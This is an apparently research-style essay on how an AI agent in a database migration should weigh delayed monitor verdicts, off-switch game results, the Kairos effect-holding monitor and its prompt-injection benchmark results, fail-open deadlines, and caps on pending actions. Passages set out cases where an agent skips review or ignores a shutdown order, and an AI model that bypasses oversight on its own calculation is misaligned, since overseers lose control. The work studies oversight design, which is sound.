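The agent can instead wait $d$ steps for the verdict, write the batch if the verdict is good and decline if it is a flag. It then gives up the gain on good batches that the monitor wrongly flags, and it suffers the loss only on harmful batches that the monitor misses:

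$$V_{\text{wait}} = (1-p)(1-f)\,G - p(1-s)\,L - cd.$$

Waiting is therefore better than acting when

$$cd < psL - (1-p)fG.$$

The right-hand side is the loss the monitor prevents on average, minus the gain missed because of its false alarms. Declining is worth 0, so the agent should wait only if $V_{\text{wait}}$ is also positive.

In the running example, acting is worth 0.58 and waiting $d$ steps for the verdict is worth $0.908 - 0.02d$, so the two break even at 16.4 steps. The agent should wait if the delay is ten steps, since waiting is then worth 0.708, but act if the delay is twenty steps, since waiting is then worth 0.508. Even with a perfect monitor, the break-even delay would be only 20 steps.

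The next table changes one parameter at a time.

| Parameter | Lower value | Break-even delay | Higher value | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, $p$ | 0.01 | 8.1 | 0.04 | 33.0 |
| Loss, $L$ | 10 | 8.1 | 40 | 33.0 |
| Cost of waiting, $c$ | 0.01 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 8.2 |
| Share of harm caught, $s$ | 0.70 | 13.8 | 0.90 | 17.8 |
| False flags, $f$ | 0 | 16.6 | 0.085 | 12.4 |
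| Gain, $G$ | 0.5 | 16.5 | 2 | 16.2 |

The range for $s$ is roughly the uncertainty that remains after testing Anthropic's classifier on 52 actions, and varying $s$ across that range moves the break-even by only four steps. An operator who has to guess $p$, $L$ and $c$ will usually gain more from refining those guesses than from measuring the monitor's catch rate more precisely.

A very poor catch rate does lower the break-even, though. The paid testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones. With $s = 0.136$, the break-even is at most 2.7 steps. After fifty or more prompts, testers refused only 5%, which puts the break-even at one step or less. Low coverage lowers it too. If the monitor reviews only a quarter of batches and doesn't reveal which, the break-even falls to 4.1 steps. If it reviews 0.2%, waiting is practically never worthwhile.

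The longest worthwhile wait grows with the stakes $L$ until $L = 49$, where it peaks at about 40 steps. Above that, acting now is worth less than declining, so the agent chooses between waiting and declining. The longest worthwhile wait then falls, reaching 32 steps at $L = 100$, because the monitor still misses 17% of harmful batches.

A thirty-minute review lasts about 64 steps at the average pace of everyday coding, so the penalty for waiting would be 1.28. That is more than a good batch gains, so no value of $L$ could justify the wait, and if the batch is too dangerous to write unreviewed, the agent should decline. The operator can make the wait worthwhile by having the agent submit ten batches for review at once, which prevents ten times as much loss for the same wait and raises the break-even to 164 steps. The operator can also give the agent other useful work during the review. If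 that reduces the penalty to 0.005 per step, a single batch justifies a wait of up to 65 steps.

Some batches are riskier than others, and the agent may be able to tell which. For a given delay, the rule then sets two thresholds. The agent should act if $p$ is below the first and decline if it is above the second:

$$p_{\text{act}} = \frac{cd + fG}{sL + fG}, \qquad p_{\text{decline}} = \frac{(1-f)G - cd}{(1-f)G + (1-s)L}.$$

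| Delay | Act if the risk is below | Decline if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 13.6% |
| 30 | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| 40 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

With a delay of 40 steps, waiting is never the best choice, whatever the risk. The agent acts if the risk is below 4.8% and otherwise declines, as it would without a monitor.

### When the monitor reports only bad news

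Now suppose the monitor sends only flags, at random times, so the agent never learns that a batch has passed. As before, a pending flag has a 10% chance of arriving at each step. False flags are rare enough to ignore.

Let $h_k$ be the chance that a flag arrives in the next step, given $k$ steps of silence. By the reasoning behind the silence formula,

$$h_k = \frac{ps\,[F(k+1) - F(k)]}{1 - psF(k)}.$$

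If the agent waits one more step and a flag arrives, it avoids the loss $L$. If no flag arrives, it can write the batch as it would have done anyway, one step later. Waiting one more step is therefore better than acting now when

$$h_k L > c.$$

| Silent steps so far | Chance of a flag in the next step | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.166% | 0.0332 |
| 1 | 0.150% | 0.0299 |
| 2 | 0.135% | 0.0270 |
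| 3 | 0.122% | 0.0243 |
| 4 | 0.110% | 0.0219 |
| 5 | 0.099% | 0.0197 |

Each step of waiting adds a loss of 0.02, so the agent waits five steps and then writes the batch, with a remaining risk of 1.33%. With a slower monitor, the agent should wait less. If a pending flag had only a 5% chance of arriving at each step, even the first step of waiting would avoid a loss of only 0.0166, which is less than the 0.02 it adds, so the agent should act immediately.

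This plan is worth 0.616, only slightly more than the 0.58 from acting at once. If the same monitor also sent an all-clear for each good batch, with the same delays, the agent should wait for the verdict however long it took. The average wait would be ten steps and the plan would be worth 0.712. All-clears make the monitor more than three times as valuable to the agent, without making it faster or more accurate, because the agent can stop waiting as soon as the review ends.

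### Why looking one step ahead works here

The agent compared acting now only with waiting one more step. In principle, waiting several steps could be worthwhile even if waiting one isn't. To rule this out, compare acting after $k$ silent steps with planning to wait $m$ more. The difference in value is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{k+m-1} \Pr(\text{no flag by } j \mid \text{no flag by } k)\,(h_j L - c).$$

In the example, $h_j$ falls at every step. Once $h_k L$ is below $c$, every term in the sum is negative, so waiting longer cannot help.

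Chow and Robbins, who studied such stopping problems in the early 1960s, called this the monotone case, meaning that once stopping looks at least as good as continuing for one more step, it always will. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) notes that researchers have used the idea extensively since.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can act too early when flags become more likely later. The monitor described earlier returns 90% of its verdicts after 5 steps and the rest after 200. If it sends only flags, none can arrive in the first four steps, so the agent writes the batch immediately and gets a value of 0.58. Waiting exactly five steps would give 0.779. The known delay in the first rule is an extreme case of the same problem, because the chance of a verdict is zero until the step when it is certain.

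Looking only one step ahead can also fail when the alternative to waiting is declining. Suppose the loss is 60 instead of 20, and a pending flag again has a 10% chance of arriving at each step. Writing the batch immediately is worth −0.22, so declining is better. One step of silence isn't enough to make the batch safe to write, so an agent that looks one step ahead expects waiting only to lower its payoff, and it declines. But sixteen steps of silence would be enough, and an agent that plans to wait that long and then write the batch gets 0.27 on average.

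The agent can avoid both mistakes by considering every possible length of wait. Nothing but silence can happen before a flag, so a plan is just a number of steps, $m$, with value

$$V(m) = (1-p)G - p\,(1 - sF(m))\,L - c\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}(1 - psF(j)).$$

The agent calculates this for each $m$, chooses the largest value and compares it with the value of declining. For a single batch, this takes a computer almost no time. Planning becomes much harder when the agent is waiting for several observations at once and can do other things in the meantime.

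### Planning with observations still on the way

Varakantham and Marecki (2012), in *Delayed Observation Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, study this more general problem. They add to a POMDP the probability, for each state and action, that the resulting observation arrives 0, 1, 2 or more steps late. The agent can continue before an observation arrives, so it has to balance the risk of acting too early against the steps it uses on stopgap actions while it waits.

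One of their test problems is a version of the tiger problem, a standard exercise for POMDP methods. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. It can open either door or listen for the tiger. In the usual version, the agent gains 10 points for finding the treasure, loses 100 for finding the tiger, and loses 1 each time it listens. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. In their version, the results of listening arrive late.

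Suppose the agent has listened three times and can't listen again. The first two answers both place the tiger on the left, and the third is late. The tiger is on the left with probability

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 97.0\%,$$

so opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.68. The third answer will agree with the others with probability 83%, which would raise the value of opening that door to 9.40. If it disagrees, opening either door would lose money on average. Suppose the agent may then leave both doors closed, for a payoff of 0. Knowing the third answer before choosing is worth $0.829 \times 9.40 \approx 7.79$, or 1.11 more than opening the door now.

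Whether to wait depends on how the delay is distributed. In an example from Varakantham and Marecki, an observation arrives immediately with probability 0.5, one step late with probability 0.3 and two steps late with probability 0.2. The third answer didn't arrive immediately, so it has a 60% chance of arriving at the next step and otherwise arrives at the one after. If each step of waiting lowers the agent's reward by 0.7, an agent that looks only one step ahead expects to gain $0.6 \times 1.11 \approx 0.67$ from waiting, which is less than 0.7, so it opens the door. But waiting until the answer arrives lowers the reward by only $0.7 \times 1.4 = 0.98$ on average, which is less than the 1.11 gained from the answer, so the agent should wait.

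To find such plans automatically, Varakantham and Marecki convert the delayed problem into an ordinary POMDP. *Testing Procedures for Sequential Processes with Delayed Observations* (Helander, Marecki and colleagues, 2017), an IBM patent application, describes the conversion in detail. Like the buffer described earlier, the new state combines the real state with observations that may not have arrived yet, but it covers only the last $D$ steps. In the tiger problem, each of these steps has up to five possibilities (either answer still on its way, either answer just arrived, or nothing left to arrive), so there are up to $2 \times 5^D$ states: 50 for $D = 2$ and about 20 million for $D = 10$. The planner therefore usually uses a $D$ shorter than the longest possible delay, which makes the plan approximate. While carrying out the plan, the agent updates its belief whenever a late observation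 arrives, even if it is more than $D$ steps late.

Varakantham and Marecki tested plans with $D$ equal to 0, 1 and 2 on five small standard problems and found that modelling the delay led to better solutions. Updating late observations while the plan runs helped in the tiger problem, but Helander and colleagues say it may not help in an information-transfer problem. These results are encouraging for planning around delays, but the problems are far smaller than a database migration. The method also requires knowing the delay distribution and how the system behaves. Karamzade and colleagues point out that the few earlier studies of delays in POMDPs, including Varakantham and Marecki's, offer no way to learn either from experience.

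### Agents that always wait

An agent could avoid all this planning by waiting after every action until it sees the result. Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007) tested such an agent in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*. With a constant delay of $k$ steps, the agent does nothing for $k$ steps after each move, until its latest observation describes the current state. It then makes the move that would be best without any delay. Walsh and colleagues note that waiting is usually not the best policy, even where it is possible.

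In the first test, an agent had to escape a small maze and lost 1 point per step. The waiting agent did well but did not reach the best possible score, because with a ten-step delay every move takes eleven steps. An agent that learned how the maze worked and predicted its own position reached the best possible score at every delay. When moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time, predicting the most likely position still beat waiting.

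However, a wrong move in the maze wastes only a little time, so the test makes waiting look worse than it would in a problem where a single mistake is irreversible. In the migration, the agent should always wait for the verdict on ordinary batches if the delay is 16 steps or less.

Two other tests show problems with waiting that don't depend on this. In Puddle World, an agent crosses an area with two puddles and incurs a large penalty for each step it spends in one. The waiting agent did badly at long delays because it stops in puddles as well as on dry ground. In Mountain Car, where the agent has to drive a car up a hill, Walsh and colleagues couldn't use the waiting agent because a moving car keeps rolling when the agent does nothing. Similarly, if an agent pauses a migration after moving customers' accounts but before moving their payments, the two databases stay inconsistent while it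 waits. An agent that may have to wait should choose a safe place to do so before it starts.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have made a more general case for postponing irreversible choices. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered land that people can develop now or later but can't restore afterwards. If information about the value of the undeveloped land will arrive later, developing now gives up the chance to use that information. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A planner who replaces uncertain payoffs with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, because the averages leave out the value of being able to decide later with more information.

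In the migration, this option value is the value of deciding after a free verdict (0.908) minus the value of acting without one (0.58). When a verdict is due in ten steps, the option value lowers the risk threshold from 4.8% to 1.2%, and the agent should write a batch immediately only if its risk is below that threshold.

The argument for waiting requires that useful information will arrive, that the agent can still act on it when it does, and that inaction is reversible. Inaction isn't always reversible. Suppose the old database is failing, and each step carries a 0.1% chance of permanently losing an unmigrated batch, at a loss of 20. This adds 0.02 to the expected loss from each step of waiting and cuts the break-even delay from 16 steps to about 8. An agent that delays revoking a leaked access key also gives an attacker more time to use it. In such cases, waiting isn't necessarily the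 cautious choice, and the agent has to compare the risk of irreversible harm from waiting with the risk from acting.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) applies similar reasoning to whether an agent will let a person stop it. The agent wants what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can take an action with unknown value $U$ to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the agent off.

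If the person knows $U$ and chooses rationally, they allow the action when $U$ is positive and stop it when $U$ is negative. Deferring to the person is then never worse than the agent's other options:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

This holds because $\max(U, 0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0 in every case. If $U$ could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better. For a batch in the migration, deferring to such a person is worth 0.98 and acting is worth 0.58.

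The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about $U$. If the person allowed a fixed share of proposals at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

Real reviewers fall in between. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calculates the value of deferring to a person who sometimes chooses wrongly. This value is the average gain from good actions the person allows, minus the average loss from bad actions they allow by mistake. With the monitor's error rates, it is 0.908 for the migration, the same as $V_{\text{wait}}$ without the penalty for delay.

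Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, find an exact boundary when the agent's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They assume that the person allows an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, so a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. The agent should defer if and only if

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

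For example, if the agent expects an action to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 2, it should defer if $\beta$ is at most 2. A person with $\beta = 2$ would wrongly allow an action worth −2 about 27% of the time. A more confident agent, with a standard deviation of 1, should defer only if $\beta$ is at most 0.5. A person with $\beta = 0.5$ would allow the same action less than 2% of the time.

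Agrawal and colleagues also show that agents that would each defer alone may fail to defer when they act together. Two such agents still defer if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. In several other cases, such as when the actions interfere with each other, they may not. An operator who has checked that each sub-agent waits for approval therefore can't assume that they will all wait when they work on the same database.

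### When deferring takes time

The original game assumes that the person's decision is free and immediate. If it takes $d$ steps, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives only when

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - cd \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

In the migration, waiting for a perfectly rational person's verdict is worthwhile for up to 20 steps, the same limit as for a perfect monitor. If the wait would be longer, an agent that shares the person's goals will write the batch without asking.

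*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 essay by Freedman and Gleave, makes this point about tasks with many steps, where the burden of asking adds up. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would never do anything unwanted, but it would be nearly useless. The best agent in this setting sometimes acts without asking, but Freedman and Gleave stress that it would still stop if told to. In the original game, acting without approval and disabling the off switch are the same choice, but a deployed agent can write a low-risk batch without asking and still obey an order to halt.

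The essay also gives an example of an agent that ignores such an order. Suppose the agent has 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The person can only allow an action or switch the agent off. The agent proposes the bad action first, and the person switches it off. The agent correctly concludes that this action is bad, but it does better by staying on and proposing the other one. Adding a third reply, meaning "not this action, but carry on", solves the problem, because an order to switch off then means that no available action is worth taking. A monitor should therefore use different messages to reject one batch and to halt the whole migration.

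In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) include a communication cost in the game. They prove that an uncertain agent should defer only if the expected benefit covers this cost, and that an agent with no uncertainty should never defer, even to a perfectly rational person. They also simulated agents that learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. Even without a communication cost, an agent that used only its best estimate of those preferences never deferred in 1,000 runs. A migration agent that acts on the most likely state has the same flaw, because it also ignores its uncertainty.

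Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep the off switch shouldn't penalize communication with the agent. For the most dangerous actions, an operator could follow this advice by leaving any penalty for waiting out of the agent's objective. The operator would then absorb the losses from the delay.

### When the agent knows something the reviewer doesn't

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that always deferring to the person can then be a mistake, even if the person is rational and consulting them carries no penalty.

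In the main example, an agent has code that will delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows which version the code is for, but they can't share this information. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
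| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person should allow the code on version 2.0, where its payoff averages 2, and refuse it on version 1.0, where it averages −1. The overall average payoff is then 1. The agent can raise this average to 7/4 by running the older code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asking only about the newer code, which could crash the computer.

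Part of the benefit arises because the agent asks only when the code is for version 2.0, so the person can infer the version from the question. If the agent could tell the person which code it has, always asking would again be the best policy, with an average payoff of 2. It would remain the best policy as long as each question reduced the payoff by less than 0.5. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, there is a best policy in which it always defers.

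Partial improvements can have the opposite effect. In a version with three operating systems, giving the person more detailed information raised the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the agent asked less often under the best policy. Letting the agent send a limited number of messages can also reduce how often it defers. Operators should therefore judge oversight first by whether the reviewer can see what the agent has seen, not by how often the agent asks for approval. The migration agent, for example, should attach the conversion log and a sample of the changed records to each request.

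Garber and colleagues assume that the agent and the person want exactly the same thing and that the agent's probabilities are correct, so these results don't imply that a deployed agent should skip reviews whenever it believes it knows better. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoffs in such a game may leave out some of what the person cares about. If the migration agent believes that 1% of batches are harmful when the true figure is 2%, it will stop waiting at a delay of 8 steps instead of 16, and its own calculation won't reveal the mistake.

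People want an off switch partly in case the agent's design contains errors. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects that the agent in the original game defers only because its own calculation favours it, so it may stop deferring if the calculation is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes making deference a separate goal that no expected gain from the agent's task can outweigh. The paper proves that such an agent defers in the partially observable game, and that in longer tasks the probability of a safety violation stays bounded even if the agent has learned its goals imperfectly.

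An agent designed this way gives up the extra payoff in the file-deletion example and waits even when a long delay outweighs the value of the task. With a 64-step review, waiting on ordinary batches would make the migration pointless. An operator could instead require approval for a short list of irreversible actions, such as deleting the old database, and let the agent use the waiting rules for everything else.

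## Holding effects back and undoing them when a flag comes late

Holding an effect lets the agent keep working while it waits for the verdict. The migration agent would write a converted batch to a staging copy, start on the next one, and move the first into the live database once its verdict arrives.

A batch held this way is worth 0.908, the same as one with a free verdict, minus any loss from holding it back. The main drawback is wasted work. If the batches are independent, a flag removes only one. But if each batch builds on the last, for example by carrying forward customers' balances, a flag also removes every batch built on the flagged one. With a delay of 64 steps, that means 63 more batches. The monitor flags about one batch in 49, so the agent throws away more than half of its work, though it still finishes far more than it would by waiting 64 steps after every batch.

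### How a monitor holds an effect

The Kairos monitor of Hempel and colleagues sits at the edge of the agent's virtual machine. Tool calls, shell commands and agent-written scripts all reach this edge as file operations or network requests, so the agent can't get around the monitor by writing a script. The monitor releases, refuses or defers each effect.

The monitor first checks each effect against a written policy. It refuses an effect that one of the operator's rules forbids. It releases an effect if the values that determine it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source and any sensitive data in it may go to that destination. It sends every other effect to a second language model or a person, who sees the user's task and a record of the agent's actions. This reviewer can't overturn a refusal, and the monitor treats a failed or unreadable answer as a refusal.

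How the monitor defers an effect depends on what the agent needs next:

| Type of effect | What the monitor does | Example in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Can be staged | Applies the change to a copy that only the agent sees | Saving a file of converted records |
| Can be stalled | Keeps the request back and gives the agent a stand-in reply | Notifying the billing service that a batch is ready |
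| Must block | Gets a decision before sending the request, because the agent needs the real reply | Fetching exchange rates from an outside provider |

After the first deferral, the agent is working from a state that may never become real. The monitor therefore groups the held effect with the effects that follow and decides on them together. It does this at the latest when something based on a stand-in reply is about to leave the machine. If the reviewer approves, the monitor applies the staged changes and sends the stalled requests. Otherwise it discards them. The agent's context still contains the discarded steps, so the monitor sends a notice that lists what didn't happen and tells the agent to continue with the rest of the task. Without this notice, the migration agent might email a customer about a transfer that was discarded.

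Letting the agent continue while its effects are held back can also produce evidence that pausing it would not. Under Kairos, the malicious hook described earlier runs while the monitor is still holding the file change, and the hook's attempt to send out the private key gives the reviewer a reason to discard the change.

The prototype can keep only one such group open at a time. Another effect that needs holding, or a request that changes something outside, forces a decision on the current group. An agent that works mostly on local files can therefore hold changes for a long time, but one that constantly writes to outside services can't.

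### What holding achieved in tests

Hempel and colleagues tested the monitor against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo, the main benchmark, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and in AutoDojo the attacker rewrites each injection to get past the defence.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Kairos | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, Kairos |
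|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

On AgentDojo, the policy alone released 83% of effects in harmless runs, and the reviewing model wrongly refused only one of the rest. Refusing every uncertain effect gave the 42.7% completion rate mentioned earlier, so deferring them instead roughly doubled the number of harmless tasks completed, with no measurable increase in successful attacks.

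Agents complete fewer tasks when effects are held repeatedly. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed during attacks fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued after one held effect were completed at 90% of their usual rate, compared with 62% for those that continued after two or more.

These results depend on the host machine and the monitor being secure, and on the agent having no other way to reach the outside. The policy also depends on the agent not disguising values to hide where they came from. Because the benchmarks simulate their tools, the researchers connected the monitor through an adapter instead of testing it at the edge of a real virtual machine. They ran each configuration once. The tests also provide little evidence about overeager agents. If the user names a database table in the task and the agent wrongly tries to delete it, the policy may well release the deletion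 immediately, because the table's name came from a trusted source.

Holding effects back can also save time. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts an agent's next tool calls while a slow tool runs, and runs them in private copies. It publishes a result only if the agent makes that call and the files the call read haven't changed. It doesn't run irreversible calls early. Coding tasks ran 1.31 and 1.35 times as fast on two benchmarks, and none of 4,010 checks accepted a result that differed from ordinary execution. However, the system would still publish a harmful action that the agent chose, because that action would also happen in ordinary execution.

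A copy can also help the monitor judge an action. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) try each proposed action on a copy of an organization's records and check the result against the organization's rules. The records include facts the agent can't see, such as who may read a document. This method gave the right decision in 93.0% of 600 runs, against 68.8% for a filter that reads only the content. The test records contained the facts needed for each decision, but a real company's records may not.

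### What to do when the deadline passes

The operator has to decide how long to hold an effect and what happens if no verdict comes. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, software that connects several monitors to one agent and gives each a deadline. If a required verdict is missing by the deadline, a fail-open system lets the action through and a fail-closed system blocks it.

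For a single batch, the better default depends on the risk $\pi$ that remains at the deadline. Releasing the batch is better than declining it if

$$\pi < \frac{G}{G + L}.$$

With a loss of 20, releasing a batch is worthwhile only if the risk is below the 4.8% limit from earlier. If good and bad verdicts take equally long, a missing verdict leaves the risk at 2%, so the operator should fail open. With the two-stage monitor that quickly clears most good batches, a missing all-clear raises the risk to 18%. Releasing the batch would then be worth about −2.8, so the operator should fail closed. If the loss is 60, the limit drops to 1.6%, and the operator should fail closed even when the risk is 2%.

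The right deadline depends on how much more the agent could learn by waiting. With the monitor that returns 90% of its verdicts after 5 steps and the other 10% after 200, a batch that has no verdict after 5 steps is worth 0.58 if the agent releases it and 0.908 if the agent holds it until the verdict arrives. Holding it for the other 195 steps therefore gains 0.328, which is worthwhile only if each step of delay loses at most 0.0017. If each step loses more than that, the deadline should be 5 steps.

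This calculation treats batches separately, which is dangerous during an outage, when every deadline expires and a fail-open system could let a faulty script run unchecked for hours. Failing open also gives an attacker a reason to slow the monitor down.

### When a check can guarantee prevention

Ferrando proves that blocking prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through a point where the system can stop it.
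2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so each check uses the true history of completed effects.
3. A required check rejects every unsafe effect before release.
4. A rejection or a failed check really does block the effect.

The proof is by induction. Let $u$ be the sequence of effects completed so far, $x$ the next proposed effect, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of safe sequences. Before the agent does anything, $u$ is empty and therefore safe. If the system blocks $x$, $u$ stays the same. If it releases $x$, the third and fourth conditions ensure that $u$ followed by $x$ is still in $\mathcal{S}$. The sequence of completed effects is therefore safe after every step.

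A verdict that arrives after the effect can't meet the third condition, though it can lead to a repair or stop the next action. Holding delays the effect, so the same slow verdict can prevent harm. Failing open at the deadline breaks the fourth condition, and an agent with another route to the database breaks the first. A monitor that misses 17% of harmful batches breaks the third, so in the migration the proof covers only the kinds of harm that the monitor always recognizes.

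The second condition matters when several sub-agents share a database. Two batches can each pass a check against the same history and still conflict once both take effect, so the system has to check and release each batch before it checks the next.

Ferrando also separates attempts from completed effects. Suppose a monitor permanently reports a violation once the agent tries to act without approval. If the system blocks the agent whenever the monitor reports a violation, one rejected attempt stops all later work, including safe work. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would let work continue, but it could erase the record of an approval or its withdrawal. It is better to check whether the current request is safe given what has actually taken place.

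In a controlled test with 6 unsafe and 28 safe requests, one monitor checked approvals and backups, and another checked the destination and contents of reports. Each alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six without blocking any safe ones. In a further test, the researcher removed the incident number from the monitor's input, and approval for one incident then allowed a report about another. The researcher wrote the requests to test these rules, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would stop a real agent's mistakes.

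### When undoing is better than waiting

Suppose the agent writes each batch to the live database at once, but a flag lets the operator recover a share $r$ of the loss. If the operator also removes good batches that the monitor wrongly flags, acting is worth

$$V_{\text{act}} = (1-p)(1-f)\,G - p(1-s)\,L - ps(1-r)\,L.$$

Waiting for the verdict is worth the same except that it avoids the last term and costs $cd$. It is therefore better only if

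$$cd < ps(1-r)\,L.$$

If nothing is recoverable, the agent should wait up to 16.6 steps, nearly the same as before. If $r = 0.9$, the limit is 1.7 steps, so if the delay is longer, the agent should act and repair any damage later. The operator can use the same formula to decide when holding is worthwhile, replacing $c$ with the loss from holding.

A high value of $r$ is hard to achieve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that offsetting actions used to undo an effect, such as refunds, may fail. If one undo in five fails completely, $r$ drops from 0.9 to 0.72 and the limit rises to 4.6 steps. Damage also spreads as other systems read the bad records. If the recoverable share starts at 90% and shrinks by 5% of its value with each step, the agent should wait up to five steps instead of one.

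Few published agent systems offer any way to undo a mistake. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works (6%) on agents that keep information between sessions. None of the 435 reported a measured success rate or cost for recovery after corruption. The share among actual systems is probably higher than 6%, because the 435 include benchmarks and other works that wouldn't be expected to have rollback. But some of the 27 can only restore the agent's own memory or compensate for a half-finished task, so even fewer can undo a payment or a deletion.

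The agent's own context is easy to restore because the system can cut it back to an earlier point, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring anything outside that context: there is a full record of the earlier state, the system has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup of the customer database can meet the first condition, but the third fails if a customer has already seen another person's payment details.

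Two researchers classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of these, 203 change something, and 115 of those are irreversible according to the draft labels. These labels are uncertain: when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, the new rating matched the draft in only 75 cases. In 67 of the other 73, the new rating classed the tool as less reversible, so the draft may overstate how reversible the tools are.

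Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, compared holding back emails and similar messages with undoing them after sending. Each of 500 trials included an event that should have stopped the message, such as a tool failure or a veto.

| Method | Messages sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Send, then compensate | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
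| Hold until the whole task is ready | 0 |
| Hold, but with messages put in the wrong class | 300 |

All the standard methods delivered every valid message. Two other methods also sent nothing by mistake, but they needed more custom code for each tool. Holding depends on the operator's list of irreversible actions. If the list treats an email as reversible, the system doesn't hold it, as the last row shows. Holding also can't make several outside effects succeed or fail together. If the agent releases two messages and the second fails, the first has still gone out.

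### Limiting the number of pending actions

An agent that acts before its verdicts arrive can build up a lot of unchecked work. If it migrates one batch per step and each verdict takes 50 steps, it migrates 50 batches before the first verdict. If each batch has a 2% chance of being harmful, one of those 50 is harmful on average.

The operator can limit this by capping pending live actions at $N$. When the agent reaches the cap, it must wait, hold further work in staging, or do something harmless until a verdict arrives. The pending actions can then cause a loss of at most $NL$, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is $1 - (1-p)^N$. With a fixed delay of $d$ steps, the agent works at no more than $N/d$ of its full speed.

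| Cap | Expected harmful actions pending | Chance of at least one | Largest possible loss from pending actions | Speed with a 50-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 200 | 20% |
| 25 | 0.5 | 40% | 500 | 50% |
| None | 1.0 | 64% | 1,000 | 100% |

If harmful batches are unrelated and nobody can repair them, the cap only spreads the same losses over a longer time. A thousand batches will still include about 20 harmful ones. The cap helps when one fault damages many batches in a row, because the agent stops before the fault does much harm.

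The overloaded monitor from earlier shows this well. It normally returns verdicts in 5 steps, but one time in ten every verdict takes 200. If a fault makes every new batch harmful, the agent damages 24.7 batches on average before the first flag. With a cap of 10, the average is

$$0.9 \times 5.2 + 0.1 \times 10.2 \approx 5.7 \text{ batches}.$$

The expected loss falls from 494 to 114. The cap never slows the agent on a normal day, because the agent has only five batches pending at a time.

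Limiting the number of actions works better than setting a time limit because agents can act so quickly. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated an agent that kept using a permission after it was withdrawn. At 100 calls per unit of time, a permission that lasted 60 units allowed 6,000 unauthorized calls. A permission that the agent had to renew after every 50 calls allowed at most 50, however fast the agent acted. But the limit applies to each permission separately. Ten sub-agents with a limit of 10 each can have 100 actions pending, so agents that write to the same database should share one limit.

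The cap also depends on how the operator decides that an action is finished. If the monitor sends only flags, nothing marks good actions as finished, so they would stay pending and the agent would soon reach the cap and stop. The operator can require all-clears or stop counting an action after a deadline, but an action dropped at the deadline may still be harmful. If some actions are much more dangerous than others, it makes more sense to cap the total possible loss than the number of actions.

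### Responding to a late flag

Suppose the flag on batch 40 arrives at step 52, when batches 41 to 51 are already live. The agent should stop dependent work, contain the damage, undo what is reversible, report the rest, and recheck whatever relied on the flagged batch.

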